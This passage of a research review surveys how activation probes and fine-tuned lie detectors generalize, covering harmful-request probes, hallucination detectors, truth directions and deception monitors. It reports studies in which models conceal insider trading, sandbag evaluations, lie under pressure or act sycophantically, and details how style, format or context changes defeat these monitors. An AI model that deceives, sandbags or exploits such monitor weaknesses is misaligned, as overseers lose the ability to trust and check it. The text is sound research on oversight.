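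These results don't show that the models lack a concept of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a request was safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of requests in each of four collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. But the question prompts a model to judge whether the request is safe, and that judgment may not be linearly readable from its activations when it is given the request alone.

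### Comparing probes with word counts

If a classifier that only counts words does as well as a probe, the probe's accuracy doesn't show that it detects anything deeper. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which estimates how much more often each word or short phrase occurs in harmful requests than in harmless ones and adds up the evidence. On the same in-distribution tests as the probes, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%.

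When the words in a text nearly determine its label, a probe that detects harm and a probe that detects those words get about the same score, so the score is weak evidence of which one a probe has learned. Telling them apart requires a test in which the words don't predict the label.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest to check whether probes rely only on wording. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each containing harmless and harmful prompts with the same alarming words, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth. The best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, had an AUROC of 0.728. Probes on four models scored between 0.878 and 0.931, so they were using information that the character counts did not capture.

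The probes' advantage over the text-only classifier was smaller on prompts from OR-Bench, which other authors had written by a different method. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.640 on these prompts, and the probes had between 0.669 and 0.840. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. From training on XSTest, the probes had learned not to flag harmless sentences like those in the dataset just because they contained alarming words, but this carried over only partly to other alarming prompts.

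Probes for other properties have also outperformed word counts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict, on three separate scales, what a query will require of a model. On ordinary queries, the probes got all three right 92% to 94% of the time, compared with 83% to 86% for classifiers given only the text. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes fell to 60% to 62% and the text classifiers to 36% to 39%.

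Probes also outperformed word-based classifiers in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which used a safety classifier's activations to catch unsafe items that the classifier had missed. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, probes caught 29% to 81% of these items. Classifiers based on short word sequences caught 7% to 56%, trailing the probe by at least 21.6 percentage points in every combination. A word-count classifier is therefore a useful minimum standard for a probe, but a probe merely matching it on one task doesn't mean that probes in general rely only on word counts.

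### Leaving out a whole dataset

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on only two collections, which makes shortcuts especially likely. Training on many is a natural remedy. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets included harmful requests, jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material, such as emails, that a model processes for a user.

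Fomin compared standard cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out testing. Standard cross-validation divides all the prompts at random, so every dataset appears in both the training and the test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. For these tests, Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 with standard cross-validation to 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing. It fell by 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, and by 15.4 and 16.5 points for two smaller Qwen models.

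Six of the datasets had official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy with and without other examples from the same source in the training data.

| Test dataset | Same source in training | Source left out |
|---|---|---|
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

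The two columns use somewhat different samples, but that is unlikely to explain gaps as large as 17 to 25 points on four of the datasets. Results also varied widely around the average. When Fomin left out InjecAgent, a dataset of prompt injections, the Llama probe still caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none. On HarmBench, the Llama probe caught 42.8%. Reading a different token raised that to 65%, but the same change reduced detection on another dataset from 71% to 29%. No single layer and token was best for all the datasets, and a builder without examples from the new setting can't know which to choose.

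The AUROC of 0.912 pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes, so it falls if the probes rank examples badly or if they rank them well but on different scales. Because the best threshold varied widely from one probe to the next, some of the lost AUROC may reflect differences in scale rather than a failure to separate malicious from harmless prompts within a dataset.

One likely cause of the gap is that a dataset's identity often reveals the label. Eleven of the 17 datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, and a linear classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations with 89.1% accuracy. A probe could therefore do very well in cross-validation by learning that prompts resembling Enron's business emails are harmless. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy still dropped by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained a substantial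 share of both classes.

Fomin tried to remove the shortcut by deleting from the activations the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, whereas deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. The average again hides large changes on individual datasets, including a gain of 21.4 points on one and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. The deleted directions apparently also carried part of the signal for malice.

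Fomin also trained a probe on SAE latents and examined the 50 with the largest weights. Fourteen of them lost at least half their weight, or switched sign, when some dataset was left out of training, which suggests that they had been useful mainly for that dataset. Yet removing all 14 changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other latents carried much the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that those particular shortcuts caused the gap. Seven standard remedies, including giving more weight to some examples and training against a classifier trained to identify the dataset, also failed to close the gap. The best improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

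Testing a probe on a dataset left out of training is stricter than cross-validation. But if the training datasets share the left-out dataset's methods and formatting, the test will underestimate how much worse the probe will perform in use.

### Detecting the task instead of the error

A probe can also learn a shortcut from a single dataset that combines different tasks. RAGTruth contains replies that language models wrote using supplied documents, and people labeled the hallucinations, which are statements the documents don't support. The models' three tasks were answering questions, summarizing news, and describing a business from structured JSON data.

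Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, noticed that hallucinations were much more common in the business descriptions. They built a detector that flags every business description and nothing else. For Llama 2 7B, its AUROC was 0.712, compared with 0.704 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. The leading method, ReDeEP, which tracks how much a model relies on the documents and how much on its own memory, scored 0.733 or 0.746, depending on the version.

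A simple calculation explains how a rule that never looks at the reply can do so well. In the test set, 82% of the business descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with about 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries. With equal numbers of each, the rule flags 54% of the replies with hallucinations and 12% of those without. For a rule that only says yes or no, the AUROC is halfway between 0.5 and 0.5 plus the full difference between those two rates:

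0.5 + (0.54 − 0.12)/2 = 0.71

A probe can easily learn this shortcut. Dubanowska and colleagues trained one on Llama 2's last layer to detect the JSON task, and it reached an AUROC of 1.0.

Scoring each task separately removes the shortcut. ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.732 overall, but only 0.636 on answers, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions. A logistic regression on the activations scored higher on all three, with 0.690, 0.638 and 0.656, so the activations held some information about hallucinations within each task.

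That information didn't carry over to other data. The logistic regression trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.514 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. It scored between 0.446 and 0.560 when trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another. But with the layer used for these transfers, it reached only 0.556 to 0.601 even when the task stayed the same, so there was little performance to lose. The RAGTruth labels also came from people and the SQuAD labels from a language model, so some of the drop between the two datasets could be concept shift.

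Dubanowska and colleagues suspect that "hallucination" covers too many kinds of error for a single detector. They suggest trying to detect something narrower, such as whether the model recognizes the person or thing it is writing about.

### Judging learners' essays

The same problem appears outside AI safety. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to judge how well someone writes in a foreign language. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, graded on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. They tested five types of probe, both linear and nonlinear, on seven models that turn texts into vectors.

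They measured agreement with the official grades on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce, with larger errors penalized more heavily. For comparison, they trained a classifier on only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

| Test essays | Probes, average | Three surface features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same nine collections | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
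| From a collection left out of training | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

The activations seemed to contain a good deal of information about proficiency beyond word and sentence length on familiar collections, but most of that advantage disappeared on unfamiliar ones. Nonlinear probes and larger models didn't solve the problem.

The essay collections contained many shortcuts for predicting grades. Only two of the 806 essays in the Italian collection were above level B1, and only one essay in a collection by French-speaking learners of English was below B1. Identifying an essay's language and topic therefore narrowed down its grade considerably.

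Two features of the test make the drop harder to interpret. First, a grade may not have meant the same thing in every collection, which would be concept shift. Grades were the average of three raters' judgments in one collection, came from ranking pairs of essays in another, and were the level of the learner's course in a third. Second, agreement scores tend to be lower when a test set covers a narrow range of grades, as most single collections do. The score for the three surface features also fell, by 0.110 compared with 0.208 for the probes, so part of the probes' decline may come from the harder test.

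### Varying the style in training

Fomin tried to correct probes without changing their training data. Changing the data works better, at least when the builder knows which property to vary. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this on deception probes for four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions under a system prompt that asked for either honest or deliberately false answers. On ordinary text, the best probe for each model had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

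Kumar then tested the probes on eight styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the largest. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the probes scored 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four. With this more varied training data, the larger model's probe no longer seemed more fragile.

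This recovery is good evidence that the activations contained a signal stable across styles, and that the probe could fit the original training data without using it. Each added style appeared with both labels, so the probe could no longer use style to tell the labels apart.

The signal may not have been deception. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may not have deceived, because models sometimes answered correctly even when told to lie. A detector of false answers can't distinguish those examples from honest ones, so its AUROC could be at most about 0.80 to 0.86. The probes scored far higher, which suggests that they were detecting the instruction to deceive, or an intention formed in response to it. Every style included that instruction, so varying the style couldn't separate it from deception. A model that decided to deceive without being told to might not produce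 the same signal.

Kumar also tested several explanations of what the probes had found, including that they were measuring the model's uncertainty, since a model might be less sure of its next word when lying. Kumar estimated uncertainty at intermediate layers as the entropy of the model's next-word predictions from those layers. Its correlation with the probe's score was never stronger than 0.454, and removing its influence lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004, so uncertainty can't have been the main signal.

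Another explanation was that the model represents deception as a single direction. Kumar used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations varied most, then trained probes on different numbers of them. The AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80 with one direction, depending on the model, at least 0.908 with five, and at least 0.977 with ten.

This test supports a narrower conclusion than Kumar's rejection of the single-direction hypothesis. The direction of greatest variation failed, but there is no particular reason why it should be the direction of deception. The original linear probes also scored each activation along a single direction, and they were almost perfect on ordinary text. The stronger evidence against a single direction is that a probe trained on one kind of deception didn't work well on others, and choosing a better layer for the new kind didn't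 fix it.

Kumar also found no evidence of a subspace, a small set of directions that together represent deception. No set of directions differed clearly from what shuffled data would produce, yet probes with five or more directions worked. Kumar interprets this to mean that many weak features carry the signal, each too faint to detect on its own. This would help explain the effect of varied styles, since a probe that combines many weak features depends less on any one of them.

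Studies of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, have found similar results. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that probes trained to distinguish test questions from ordinary chat mostly followed the prompt's format, and failed when the researcher gave one kind of prompt the format of the other. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that probes picked up a real signal of the context when the training examples were paired so that format no longer predicted the label.

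### Moving a probe to a new model

All these tests changed the text and kept the model fixed. The reverse happens when a developer updates a model, and a probe trained on the old activations has to read new ones. Tsatsos took the XSTest probes for four base models (models trained only to predict text) and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled model that had been trained further on reasoning written by a stronger model.

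For each model, Tsatsos computed the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. This direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees in the successor models, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

Geometry explains part of this. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts form two bell curves of equal width, a probe direction that is off by an angle θ keeps cos θ of the distance between their centers. At 30 degrees, 87% of that distance remains, which would lower a probe's AUROC only from 0.93 to about 0.90.

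The probes lost even less than the angles predicted, keeping 88% to 98% of the distance in the distilled models rather than 82% to 86%. This is probably because the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts had turned partly into directions that don't affect the probe's score. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", had turned by similar amounts in the distilled models, so the change wasn't specific to the representation of harm.

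The probes' decisions about which prompts to flag were less stable than their rankings of the prompts. At the same threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Changing the data had a larger effect than changing the model. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench, because they gave them lower scores.

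## Transfer tests for probes of truth and lying

Researchers who study truth and lying usually test a probe by training it on one kind of statement or lie and trying it on another. In one of the earliest of these transfer tests, the two kinds of statement differed by little more than the word "not".

### Negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's non-linear probes for LLaMA 30b. After training on other topics, the probes judged 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of these statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on the negated versions was 37% to 41%, worse than guessing.

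This result is a real-text version of the two-bit example. If the probes had learned only the truth of the core claim, they would have been right on about 18% of the negated statements (100% minus 82%). They scored between 18% and chance, so they had probably learned a mixture of signals.

Levinstein and Herrmann next trained probes on all the original topics, including the scientific statements, and added 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%. The negated sentences made up only about 3% of this training set, and Nagarajan and colleagues' work suggests that so small a share has little influence on the rule a classifier learns. A non-linear probe can in principle learn a rule that covers both negated and non-negated sentences.

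Levinstein and Herrmann raise a broader objection that adding more negated sentences would not answer. People can label only statements whose truth is settled, so the labels can't separate "true" from "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". A probe that tracked either of those properties would pass every test that researchers can label. It could still fail on a claim that only the model can check, which is where a lie detector would be most useful.

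### Two directions for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded with cleaner data, made up of simple, unambiguous statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They paired each set with its negations or opposites. In the middle layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated clearly, and so did their negations, but along directions almost at right angles to each other. In earlier layers the two directions were opposite, and in later layers they lined up. Model size had a similar effect. The direction separating true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model, but the two directions were the same in the 70-billion-parameter model.

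Marks and Tegmark proposed that the activations carry two features. One is truth, and the other might be close association, such as the link between Paris and France, which goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found the same structure in models from several families. They described a general truth direction and a second direction that also separates true from false statements, but reverses when the statement contains a negation. The second direction therefore matches the truth of the core claim, which is bit *a* in the two-bit example. The general direction carries *a* XOR *b*, so the model has already computed the XOR, which a linear probe can't compute from *a* and *b*.

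A calculation shows how these two features could produce all three arrangements. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and define c the same way for its core claim. Suppose the activation is (t, kc), where k is the strength of the core-claim signal relative to the truth signal. In plain statements c equals t, so a difference-of-means probe trained on them has the direction (1, k) and gives each statement the score t + k²c. In negated statements c equals −t, so the score becomes (1 − k²)t.

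| Strength k | Score on plain statements | Score on negated statements | AUROC on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5t | −3t | 0 |
| 1 | 2t | 0 | 0.5 |
| ½ | 1.25t | 0.75t | 1 |

The probe classifies plain statements perfectly in every row, so its in-distribution score cannot be used to tell which row applies. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements removes the ambiguity. c then averages zero among true statements, the probe's direction is (1, 0), and its classifications are correct in every row.

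*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured both signals at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the core-claim direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 9%, which corresponds to a k of roughly 2. Probes trained on plain statements about cities inverted at these depths, with an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions in layers 4 to 10. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analyzed, each direction explained about a third of the variation. A few layers later, the general direction dominated, and the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the model represents truth with this pair of directions only at one stage of its processing.

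Transfer depends on the model as well as the layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and counted a transfer to negations as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5, a lenient threshold because 0.5 is chance. None of the six transfers succeeded on Llama-2-7B, four did on Llama-3.1-8B, and all six did on the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. Linear and non-linear probes gave much the same results on the stronger models. Bao and colleagues therefore dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis and argue that the inconsistency was in the older models, not in the probes. But they read only one layer per model, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two signals about equally strong. Some of the failures that Bao and colleagues attribute to the model may have come from the choice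 of layer.

Probes can now largely handle negation of simple facts in capable models, provided the builder chooses a suitable layer or includes negated examples. But this doesn't show that the direction a probe finds represents truth. Marks and Tegmark tested whether it could instead represent the probability of the text. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 for plain statements about Spanish words, but −0.89 for the negated versions, because a model tends to complete "The Spanish word 'carne' does not mean" with the word's actual meaning, which makes the statement false. Probes trained to recognize probable text did worse than chance at identifying true statements when probability and truth conflicted, so the truth probes were using something else.

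Their causal test is harder to interpret. They added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far LLaMA-2-13B shifted towards labelling them true, with 1 meaning a complete shift. For probes trained on statements about cities, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction only 0.13, although the two probes classified the statements about equally well. But a difference-of-means direction trained on probable and improbable text with no factual content scored 0.70. Evidently, a direction can change whether the model labels a statement true even if it doesn't detect truth well.

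### Harder statements and longer conversations

Bürger and colleagues also applied their probe to lies that a model told in realistic scenarios, such as a conversation in which it had a reason to mislead a customer. Their conference abstract gives an accuracy of 82% on these lies. The online summary of *Truth is Universal* gives 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression, on 52 scenarios. Below the summary, a reader asked whether the general truth direction might be a combination of other features that would stop occurring together in new data. The reply was that the researchers couldn't rule this out, since they couldn't test every possible shift in the data.

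Later tests did find shifts on which truth directions fail. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on progressively harder statements about cities. Probes trained on single facts still worked on two facts joined by "and", but not on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Even a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on lists of five. The drop already appeared with three cities, when the model could no longer rely on checking whether two cities were both in the country. Arithmetic showed the same pattern, with a probe trained on two-operation sums scoring about 0.65 on three-operation sums.

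These failures may be due more to the model than to the probe. Even a probe trained and tested on the five-city lists would get an AUROC of only about 0.75. If the model hasn't computed whether a claim is true by the last word, its activations there don't contain that information, so no probe can find it. This is less of a problem for lie detectors, because a model can lie only about claims whose truth it has computed.

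Probe failures are more troubling when the change leaves the facts alone. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy on arithmetic and on the harder factual statements at many layers. But when the question was present in both training and testing, probes trained on arithmetic worked almost perfectly on simple facts, which they hadn't done without it. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Most truth probes read only the final token, which may come after something true has followed the lie.

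### From false statements to strategic deception

A monitor for dangerous behaviour has to catch a model that misleads people in pursuit of a goal. The best-known attempt is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt probes that include versions trained on both of the Apollo paper's training sets.

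One training set presents each true fact twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to identify the instruction from the activations on all but the last five tokens of the fact. Bajwa and Poesio later used almost the same design. The other training set consists of short role-play scenarios in which a character has a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone, and the probe learns to separate the honest replies from the deceptive ones.

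The tests used Llama-3.3-70B and were quite unlike either training set. In one, the model acts as a stock trader who has traded on an insider tip and then conceals the reason from a manager. In another, it sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. The probe trained on paired instructions had an AUROC above 0.96 on both. This was strong transfer for a linear classifier trained on trivia, and it is the main reason so many later studies use the same method.

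As its other main result, the paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies, with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work in 2026, they found an error in the released code that set this threshold. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

The correction doesn't change the AUROC. The probe ranked replies as well as reported but needed a stricter cut-off. A detection rate of 73% would still be useful in a first filter. However, the 1% false-positive rate is for replies to everyday requests, such as tips for staying healthy. The probe may score an honest reply from a trader under pressure from a manager as more deceptive than a healthy recipe, so the false-positive rate among honest replies in that kind of situation could be higher.

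### Lies of different kinds

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test whether detectors work across many kinds of lie. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. The benchmark includes lies that a prompt calls for and lies instilled by training. Cooney and colleagues report that the Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

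Results on individual parts of the benchmark vary enormously:

- **Instructed lies.** The prompt tells the model to deceive, and the reply counts as a lie if it gets wrong a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. These are the lies on which Goyal and colleagues trained their probes, which reached an average AUROC of 0.99 on new examples.
- **The convincing game.** The prompt again calls for a lie, and an instruction-pair probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.984.
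- **Lies under harm pressure.** A user's harmful purpose leads the model to deny knowing an answer or to switch it, without any instruction to lie. On switched answers, Goyal and colleagues' probes were no better than chance.

These figures come from different probes and models, so the comparison is rough. Even within Goyal and colleagues' experiment, only Llama's data included every kind of lie, while Gemma's included only the convincing game and two other models' included only harm pressure. Their average of 0.67 on new lies therefore depends partly on which lies came from each model. Still, the figures suggest that probes trained on instructions to deceive do best on lies that follow such instructions.

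Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested whether a better choice of instruction would help. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, factual statements, layer and method of selecting tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and no other choice accounted for more than 2.7%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on how much each choice varied, and the instructions ranged from white lies to forgery while the statements were all simple facts. But the results suggest that rewording the instruction would improve a probe more than collecting more facts would.

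Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The table shows AUROC on five of those datasets. MASK is a benchmark in which a model has an incentive to contradict what it says when asked neutrally.

| Test set | Generic instruction pair | Best targeted pair |
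|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the generic pair. A probe trained on it scored 0.518 on sandbagging with Gemma 2 9B, compared with more than 0.96 in their own test with Llama-3.3-70B, so transfer that succeeds on one model may fail on another.

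Across all ten datasets, the generic pair averaged 0.689, the best single alternative 0.721, and the best targeted pair for each dataset 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose each dataset's best pair using results on that same dataset. When they chose the best probe on one half of the data and tested it on the other, the same probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the advantage is partly real. They also generated new test sets for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for eight kinds, compared with three expected by chance, and beat the generic probe for 12. But when Cooney and colleagues tried these more varied training sets on their own collection of prompted lies, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

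### Mistaking obedience for honesty

The probe scored 0.374 on known facts, below the 0.5 expected from a probe that finds no signal, because it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its ratings would raise the score to 0.626, so most of the apparent gain from a targeted instruction came from correcting their direction.

In one MASK scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. The model answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the generic probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe treats honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

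Von Klinski and colleagues tested this idea on Llama-3.3-70B. They asked simple questions, such as "What is 7+6?", and told the model to put its answer in square brackets. The correct answer then appeared in round brackets, breaking the instruction, and a wrong answer appeared in square brackets. A probe that tracks truth should score the correct answer higher. All but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39, below chance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' paired-instruction probe scored 0.17 and their role-play probe 0.39. The exception scored 0.96, but it was built from a single question, and its direction was reversed on several other tests.

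The lowest score, 0.03, came from the probe with the most training data, almost 130,000 replies. In that data, honest replies repeated information from the system prompt and dishonest ones contradicted it, so honesty always coincided with obedience. The paired instructions may contain a similar shortcut, because a true fact that follows an instruction to deceive is labeled "deceptive" and also disobeys the instruction. Cutting off the last few tokens weakens this link, but the start of a sentence often makes its ending predictable.

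In another test, earlier examples in the prompt made false answers more probable than true ones. Truth probes trained on plain and negated statements still scored at least 0.98, but the paired-instruction probe's score fell to 0.40.

Von Klinski and colleagues broke this link by adding yes-or-no questions, with an instruction to answer incorrectly, to the plain and negated statements in the training data. The false answer to these questions both followed the instruction and was by far the more probable one. A logistic regression trained on this mixture scored 1.000 on both tests. The researchers note that this is not very surprising, since the training data contained the same conflicts as the tests. The probe also outperformed all the earlier ones on falsehoods from role-played characters, which is better evidence because its training data included none of these. The activations of Llama-3.3-70B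 therefore contained a linear signal of truth that held across all these changes, but a probe could fit most earlier training sets just as well without it.

### Restricting what the probe can use

Another way to rule out shortcuts is to limit the directions a probe can use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (ICML 2026) reports results for linear probes that use only a few principal components of the training activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. Some of Kumar's probes are limited in the same way.

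On Llama-3.1-8B and three unfamiliar deception datasets, probes restricted in this way nearly matched probes trained on the test data themselves. A small part of the space covered by the old data therefore already contained a good linear rule for the new data. In terms of Ben-David's bound, this suggests that a single family of simple probes could do well in both settings, and that ordinary training had selected the wrong probe from that family.

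Finding the right components without labels from the new setting is difficult. The researchers had a language model read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each component and judge whether the contrast looked like a form of deception that would carry over. Keeping the components it rated highest closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the ideal choice of components on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. The components the ordinary probe relied on most seemed to reflect surface features of its training texts, while the useful ones expressed the same contrast more abstractly.

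The method can discard a shortcut only if something in the training data separates it from the concept. In the earlier example with honesty and an evasive tone, every training activation lay on a single line, so the only principal component mixed the two completely. Real activations vary in many more ways, which is presumably why the method works at all. But a shortcut that accompanies every lie in the training data could still share a component with lying.

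### Fine-tuning a model as the detector

Almost all of these detectors are linear, but the limits of weighted sums may not fully explain their failures, because a far more powerful detector also failed to generalize. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) used a whole language model as the detector. The dataset had about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. The models denied abilities, agreed with users' mistakes, gave false explanations of their reasoning and contradicted facts that they stated correctly when asked neutrally. GPT-5 then checked the labels against everything known about each case and changed about a quarter of them.

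Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript followed by a question such as "Did you lie?" and answer A for yes or B for no. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers. They trained each detector on about 5,000 examples covering half the types of lie.

| Detector | Lies tested | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 before fine-tuning | Types used for training | 0.60 |
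| Gemma 3 after fine-tuning | Types used for training | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 after fine-tuning | Other types | 0.70–0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted only | Its own lies | 0.98–0.99 |

On unfamiliar types of lies, the fine-tuned detector was barely better than the same model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a wider mix of lies closed the gap. Kumar's deception probes recovered when their training data included more writing styles, but every style came with the same instruction to deceive, whereas a new type of lie may have little in common with the old ones.

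This result is evidence that the limits of linear probes don't fully explain the failure to transfer. A model's preference for A over B is close to a linear readout of its last activation, but fine-tuning adjusts the layers that produce this activation. The model can therefore compute whatever combination of features the readout needs, such as the missing product in the two-bit example or the bent boundary that superposition requires. If the only obstacle were that a weighted sum can't express the right rule, the fine-tuned model should have transferred much better. It is more likely that many rules fit the training lies and the data don't single out the one that generalizes. Levinstein and Herrmann's non-linear probes had also failed on "not", despite having similar flexibility.

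The experiment doesn't rule out that a linear probe's weighted sum is inadequate for some lies, even with a better training set. LoRA restricts how much the layers can change, and Hopkins and colleagues trained for only five passes through the data. They also note that methods that read activations directly might do better than training a model on its answers.

The score of 0.98 to 0.99 came from Qwen3-235B, a different and much larger model, judging its own transcripts. It doesn't show that prompting would have done as well on Gemma's lies, where the prompted 27-billion-parameter Gemma scored between 0.46 and 0.80. Another language model had determined the labels, so part of the high score could reflect two capable models classifying lies in similar ways. But the result does show that a detector can recognize many kinds of lie without training on labelled lies. A large model has learned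 from ordinary text what lying is, and a prompt can make use of that, while a detector trained on a few thousand narrow examples may learn something more specific.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failed transfer:

- **The model may have no access to the cause of its answer.** In one setting, a star beside a multiple-choice option led the model to choose it, and the model then justified the choice without mentioning the star. The process that writes the explanation may not represent the star's influence at all. If so, the model is making up a plausible reason and concealing nothing, and the label refers to a fact that the detector can't find by introspection. It fits this account that models did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked about themselves.
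- **Some of the lies may be reflexes.** A model that is unsure of an answer may switch to the user's view because of how the user phrased the question, with no aim of misleading anyone. For one form of sycophancy, GPT-5 changed 46% of the original labels. A detector trained on such examples may learn to recognize agreement.
- **The context may change what the model believes.** A model playing a company's spokesperson may, while in that role, represent the company's account as true. Its answer then contradicts what it says elsewhere without being a lie, and the detector learns to notice the change of context.

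These explanations apply to different settings, and Hopkins and colleagues didn't test any of them by examining the models' internals. But in each setting, a detector can score highly on familiar data by learning the setting's outward form. The successful transfers fit this view. A detector trained on a model's false denials that it could produce text art also caught deliberately bad chess, and in both cases the model was pretending to lack an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play, and detectors trained on other types of lying could barely detect sandbagging.

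### One concept or several

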